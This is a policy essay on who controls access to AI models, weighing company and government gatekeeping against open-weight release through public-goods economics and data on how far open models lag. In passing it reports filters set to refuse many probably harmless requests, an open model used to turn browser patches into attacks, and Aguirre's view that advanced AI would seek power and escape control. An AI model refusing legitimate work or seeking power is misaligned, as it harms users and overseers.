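Without government control, companies would still decide who could use their models. Anthropic chose to limit Mythos in April, before any executive order. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause on the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic also decides how strict the filters on its public models are, and it deliberately set Fable 5's to block many requests that were probably harmless. A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it internally, so the danger of exclusive access remains even if the company has good reasons to be cautious.

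Companies can also change what customers get without telling them. Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy that could silently make answers worse for users who seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski objects less to the policy itself than to Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to make that decision.

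A customer refused by one AI company may be accepted by another, whereas the Commerce Department can stop every American company from serving that customer. For example, Google offers its AI services in Hong Kong and OpenAI does not, according to Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing*. These differences weaken security, since a hostile buyer needs only one company to accept it. Companies' decisions could also become more alike, because after the shutdown Anthropic began drafting a common standard for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. OpenAI was not in the initial group, according to Fortune (2026), so a few companies could end up writing a test that governments then apply to their competitors.

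### Whether the public gatekeeper is more accountable

People who prefer a public gatekeeper point out that voters can remove a government and judges can overrule it. The events of 2026 support this only in part, though a court did strike down the Pentagon's blacklisting and a House committee made Kessler answer questions in public. Anthropic's customers have no comparable power over the company.

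But these checks worked best when the government had made a formal decision that someone could challenge. A private letter, a request to delay a launch and an unpublished framework are much harder to contest. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic published more of its reasoning than the government did, including test results that outsiders could try to reproduce. It had commercial reasons to do so, and a company under less public pressure might have published nothing.

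The government's control over access to the strongest models could become more accountable if Congress gave it a proper legal basis. Anthropic supports this in principle. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An article in War on the Rocks proposes a review agency that would bear the burden of proof. Independent experts would need to confirm the danger, courts could review the decision, and an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. With a 14-day deadline, for example, the June order would have expired on June 26 unless officials had produced evidence that outside experts confirmed.

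## Open-weight models, which can be copied without an allocator

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone in June because customers reached the model only through hosted services. A Commerce Department order could not have done the same to an open-weight model, because anyone may download its weights and run them. Once copies are on thousands of computers in dozens of countries, new users can get the model without anyone's permission, and a policy change can't take it away from those who already have it.

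Money, shares and chip-hours have to be divided, so somebody must decide who gets how much. Nobody has to divide a set of weights.

### Goods that one more user does not use up

Paul Samuelson gave economists their modern definition of a public good in a three-page paper, *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). With an ordinary good such as bread, the total supply $X$ is the sum of what each person gets. With what Samuelson called a collective consumption good, everyone can have the whole supply at once:

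$$\text{Bread: } X = X_1 + X_2 + \dots + X_n \qquad \text{Collective good: } X = X_1 = X_2 = \dots = X_n$$

A collective good is worth producing if the total that everyone would pay for it covers its cost. The money is hard to collect because each person does best by pretending not to want the good and letting others pay. But once the good exists, keeping anyone out is wasteful, since an extra user costs nothing. James Buchanan makes this point about pure public goods in his 1968 chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods* (Econlib).

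Weights on a company's private servers differ from Samuelson's collective goods because the company can keep people out. *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (Buchanan, 1965) works out how large a group should share a good of this sort. Each new member of a swimming club lowers the others' share of the bill but makes the pool more crowded, so the club should stop admitting people when the added crowding outweighs the savings. If the good never gets crowded, the best club is infinitely large. For example, if a model costs $4.8 billion to train, doubling the membership from 40 million to 80 million would cut each member's share from $120 to $60 without making anyone's copy work worse.

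Rationing a model's weights creates scarcity by choice. A company that turns customers away may be short of chips, but that shortage doesn't explain why it would also refuse people who offer to run the model on their own chips.

There is a good economic argument for letting it refuse. Romer (1990) points out in *Endogenous Technological Change* that technology alone determines whether a good is rival, but law also affects whether it is excludable. Copyright or encryption can make a program's code excludable. In Romer's example, engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a hard disk drive, and a factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. If competition pushes the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, sales cover the factory and the workers but leave nothing for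 the engineers. Firms that pay for designs out of sales therefore need some power to charge more than the cost of making another unit.

Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, show what can go wrong when firms have that power. They study data, which any number of firms can use at once, and treat the algorithm trained on it as an idea in Romer's sense. A firm may hoard its data because it fears a rival will use it to build something better. In their numerical examples, hoarding can do a lot of damage, and a government that sharply limits the use of data to protect privacy may do even more. Letting consumers own their data comes close to the best outcome over a broad range of assumptions, because consumers sell the same data to every firm that wants it.

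Owners with no competing product to protect are probably the most willing to share a model. A company that sells chips or cloud computing may gain customers by releasing its model's weights, whereas one that relies on chatbot subscriptions loses them.

### One gatekeeper or many hosts

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 100 million people might use a model, and what they would pay for it is spread evenly between nothing and $50 a month. Training costs $4.8 billion once. Serving each user costs $10 a month, mainly for chips and electricity. At a monthly price of $p$ dollars, the number of customers in millions is

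$$N = 100 - 2p$$

A single gatekeeper maximizes $(p - 10)(100 - 2p)$ by charging $30. At that price it serves 40 million people and earns $800 million a month above the cost of serving them. If the developer releases the weights instead, any hosting company can offer the model, and competition pushes the price towards $10. The table also includes a club that charges just enough to recover the training cost over a year.

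| Arrangement | Monthly price | People served | Left each month for training | People who would cover their own cost but go without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gatekeeper | $30.00 | 40 million | $800 million | 40 million |
| Club that breaks even in a year | $15.86 | 68 million | $400 million | 12 million |
| Open release, competing hosts | $10.00 | 80 million | Nothing | None |

With open release, users gain $1.6 billion a month over what they pay the hosts, so within three months their gains add up to the cost of training the model. But no host has any reason to pay that cost. Another 20 million people would not pay even $10 a month, so they go without the model under all three arrangements. Serving them free would cost $200 million a month, and open release does not provide that money.

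Open release also reduces what a user loses when a host refuses service. Someone who values the model at $50 a month and pays a single gatekeeper $30 loses the $20 difference if it closes the account. With many hosts, the same person pays $10 and can switch to another host at the same price after a refusal. In the formula for the price of disloyalty, $L = p\,(B - O)$, the outside option $O$ is then worth as much as the benefit $B$, so $L$ is zero however closely users are watched. A patron therefore cannot control users by threatening to cut off their access to a model anyone can copy, as long as the hosts decide independently.

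A compromise is to keep the model closed for a while and then release it, much as a patent expires. In the example, six months of gatekeeping repays the whole training cost and three months repays half. Something similar happens unplanned when an open competitor catches up with a closed model. A longer wait for an open model leaves more money for training but keeps users dependent on the gatekeeper for longer.

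### How far behind open models are

Open-weight models are now about three months behind closed ones by one good measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open model's score on a common index and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but the measured lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

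The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Chinese models also lead in use. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends developers' requests to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most-used models in August were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Three months is probably a low estimate of the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and put open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests whose questions are public, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, which developers can't prepare for. In July, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot's previous model was six months behind and thought it probably did better on benchmarks than in practice. Raschka notes that companies may also have stronger models they have not released.

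The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) bases its six-to-seven-month figure on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that was the best open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability in October. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The two organisations used different tests, so the later figure doesn't mean that open models have fallen further behind.

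Open models have improved a lot since 2023. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* gives Llama 2, Meta's 2023 open model, a combined score of 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models have since stayed a few months behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, calls this "perpetual catch-up", because closed developers keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

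A lag of this size hardly matters to most of the people a gatekeeper might threaten. A newspaper that loses its account with a closed provider can switch to an open-weight model roughly as capable as the one its staff were using in September. The lag matters much more to a bank defending itself against attackers who have the newest model.

### What a free download does not include

Few people who download the largest open models can run them. The weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, take up about 1.56 terabytes. A study of open models by the browser maker Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips for serving it, according to Tom's Hardware. Even a minimal installation needs eight of Nvidia's large GB300 chips. Electricity adds to the cost. H100 chips in a large cluster draw 1.25 kilowatts each. At that rate, 64 chips would draw 80 kilowatts, about as much as 65 American homes.

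Smaller models need much less hardware, but they are also weaker. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 below. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models running on consumer hardware matched frontier models from a year earlier or less. A person who runs a model on their own hardware can therefore be perhaps a year behind the frontier, compared with a few months for someone who relies on a host.

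Most users rely on a host to run the model, so chips still have to be shared out, as they are in South Korea's free service. A government that can't stop people from having a model can still refuse them chips to run it on. Moonshot ran short in July and stopped taking new subscribers for a time, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. It had not yet released the weights, so customers it turned away could not use the model through another host. Once the weights are out, a company that runs short can lose customers to rival hosts.

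Garrido-Merchán adds that, although copying a data set or a model takes nothing from anyone, the less visible work of hosting it, documenting it and defending its licence uses labour that could go elsewhere. Users can benefit without contributing, which is again the problem Samuelson described.

Closed developers also keep what they learn from their customers to themselves. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert expects them to have an advantage where they can train directly on users' feedback. Every developer could learn from the same feedback, but the company that collected it has good reason to hoard it, as Jones and Tonetti describe.

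### Who pays for the next model

Open models account for about a third of AI use but only 4 per cent of the revenue, according to Mozilla. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but this finding is inconvenient for its cause and is consistent with the example, in which competition between hosts leaves no money for training. Lambert thinks the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability.

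The money for open-weight models has to come from somebody with another reason to pay. Investors may hope to sell subscriptions to a hosted version, and a cloud company may want customers for its chips. Governments pay because they want a domestic industry or less dependence on foreign firms. Mozilla names the EU, Canada and India as public investors in open AI.

When a model's weights are openly released, an allocating body can no longer choose who receives the model, but it can still choose who develops it. India's grant of chips to Sarvam, for example, put other Indian start-ups at a disadvantage. If publicly funded developers had to publish their weights, those start-ups could at least build on the resulting model. The choice of developer would still matter a good deal, because the chosen company would gain experienced staff and decide which languages the model handled well and which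 subjects it was trained not to discuss.

A levy on hosting could make this less dependent on favours. In the example, charging $5.86 a month for each hosted user would raise the $400 million a month needed to fund training over a year. But whoever divided the proceeds among developers would have the power that open release was meant to remove. A published formula, such as a fixed sum for each million tokens that hosts generate with a developer's model, would leave officials little room to favour friends, although developers would try to inflate their token counts.

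Open models may also depend to some extent on closed ones. In September three American security agencies alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 partly on the outputs of Claude Fable 5, a practice called distillation. Mozilla's study, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, calls the claim "asserted, and unshown", while Mowshowitz thinks distillation clearly contributed to K3 but is nowhere near the whole explanation for it. If the agencies are right, Anthropic's paying customers helped to fund an open model. In that case, open models might improve more slowly than they do today if every developer released its weights.

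### Misuse that nobody can undo

A developer that discovers a dangerous use of a hosted model can add a filter or close an account, but it can do neither with open weights. Users can also remove any built-in safeguards. The Decoder reports that the AI Security Institute calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix some time before the update reaches users' computers, and anyone who reads that code can work out what was broken. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed a single click from the victim. An attacker using a private copy of the model would have had no provider monitoring its use.

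Part of the answer is to give defenders more time. Those with early access to closed models have a head start until an open model catches up. Software makers can also shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, and open developers can delay releasing weights. Z.ai postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights on safety grounds. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given that reason for a delay.

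None of this helps against harms that people can't repair quickly. A software company can fix a browser in days, but if someone used a model to learn how to make a dangerous virus, the virus could kill many people before anyone had a vaccine. Buchanan argues against excluding anyone on the assumption that one person's use doesn't harm the others, but here it plainly could. Keeping such a model's weights closed seems right, even though it would disadvantage some honest researchers.

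Somebody must then decide which models are too dangerous to release, and an official could abuse that power by delaying one developer's model while approving a competitor's. But the decision is made once for each model and applies to everyone who might download it. The official therefore can't use it to reward a loyal hospital or punish a critical newspaper, as they could with a secret list of approved users.

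### Whether copies spread power

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that AI systems that match or exceed people in autonomy, breadth and intelligence at the same time will "absorb and seek power rather than grant it". Much of the economy would come to run through AI owned by a handful of companies, and the AI would eventually escape anyone's control. If Aguirre is right, distributing copies of such systems widely would not give power to the people who received them.

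If an AI is beyond human control, its copies would be no safer with a gatekeeper than with the public, which is why Aguirre wants nobody to build such a system. Neither open release nor any other scheme for sharing AI solves this problem.

The worry about companies applies to models that people can control, and it seems partly right for those models. Open weights give everyone a model of the same quality, but the number of copies each person can run depends on how many chips they have. Someone who rents 64 chips can run one installation of Kimi K3, while a company with a million similar chips could run about 15,600. The company's advantage makes no difference to a tenant checking a lease, who needs only one good answer. It could be decisive in an argument with thousands of automated lobbyists or a race to design a new drug. Open weights therefore work well for spreading benefits that require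 only one copy of a model, but do little to spread those that depend on running many.

Aguirre's own remedy would also centralise power. It would put hard limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, enforced partly by security features in the chips. Some authority would have to meter every large cluster and be able to restrict it. Aguirre accepts such government control because the alternative looks worse. His remedy would still allow powerful AI tools that lack the dangerous combination of abilities, and developers could presumably release some of them openly.

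### If the releases stop

People who rely on open models depend on companies that have not promised to keep releasing them. Meta's Ravid Shwartz Ziv, quoted by Big Technology, thinks big firms such as Nvidia and Microsoft release models mostly for publicity and to get people using their technology. Shwartz Ziv says a few researchers inside the company usually make the decision, "and it can change next week", and that nobody really knows why the Chinese labs release models. Moonshot, one of those labs, has told investors that it plans to list its shares in Hong Kong, and shareholders may be less keen to give its models away.

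The loss would be gradual, unlike when an account is cancelled. Everyone would keep the models they had, and a café's bookkeeping agent would go on working. After a year without releases, the best open model would be about 15 months behind the newest models instead of three, and people who competed with users of those models would feel the gap much sooner than the café.

Users could improve their old copies but would struggle to build a successor. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. However, a different company can take over. In July 2024 the leading open model was Meta's Llama 3.1, which Raschka puts 71 days behind at its release. Chinese developers have since taken the lead, and people who had downloaded Llama kept their copies.

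A government could stop several developers at once from releasing open weights. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft exempts technology that open-source releases have already made public and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The exemption is welcome, but it mainly covers weights that no government could recall. A model still on its developer's servers is not yet public, and if releasing it needed even a simplified licence, an official in Beijing could decide when the rest of the world received it.

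Raschka's figures give a rough idea of how far such a decision would set users back. Without Chinese models, they could turn to Amazon's Ergo, which was 84 days further behind than Kimi on 3 December. A hospital that had built its records system around Kimi could keep its copy running and switch to Ergo's successors when they overtook Kimi. The hospital would then depend on Amazon to keep releasing them, and Amazon also owns a large share of the chips they run on.
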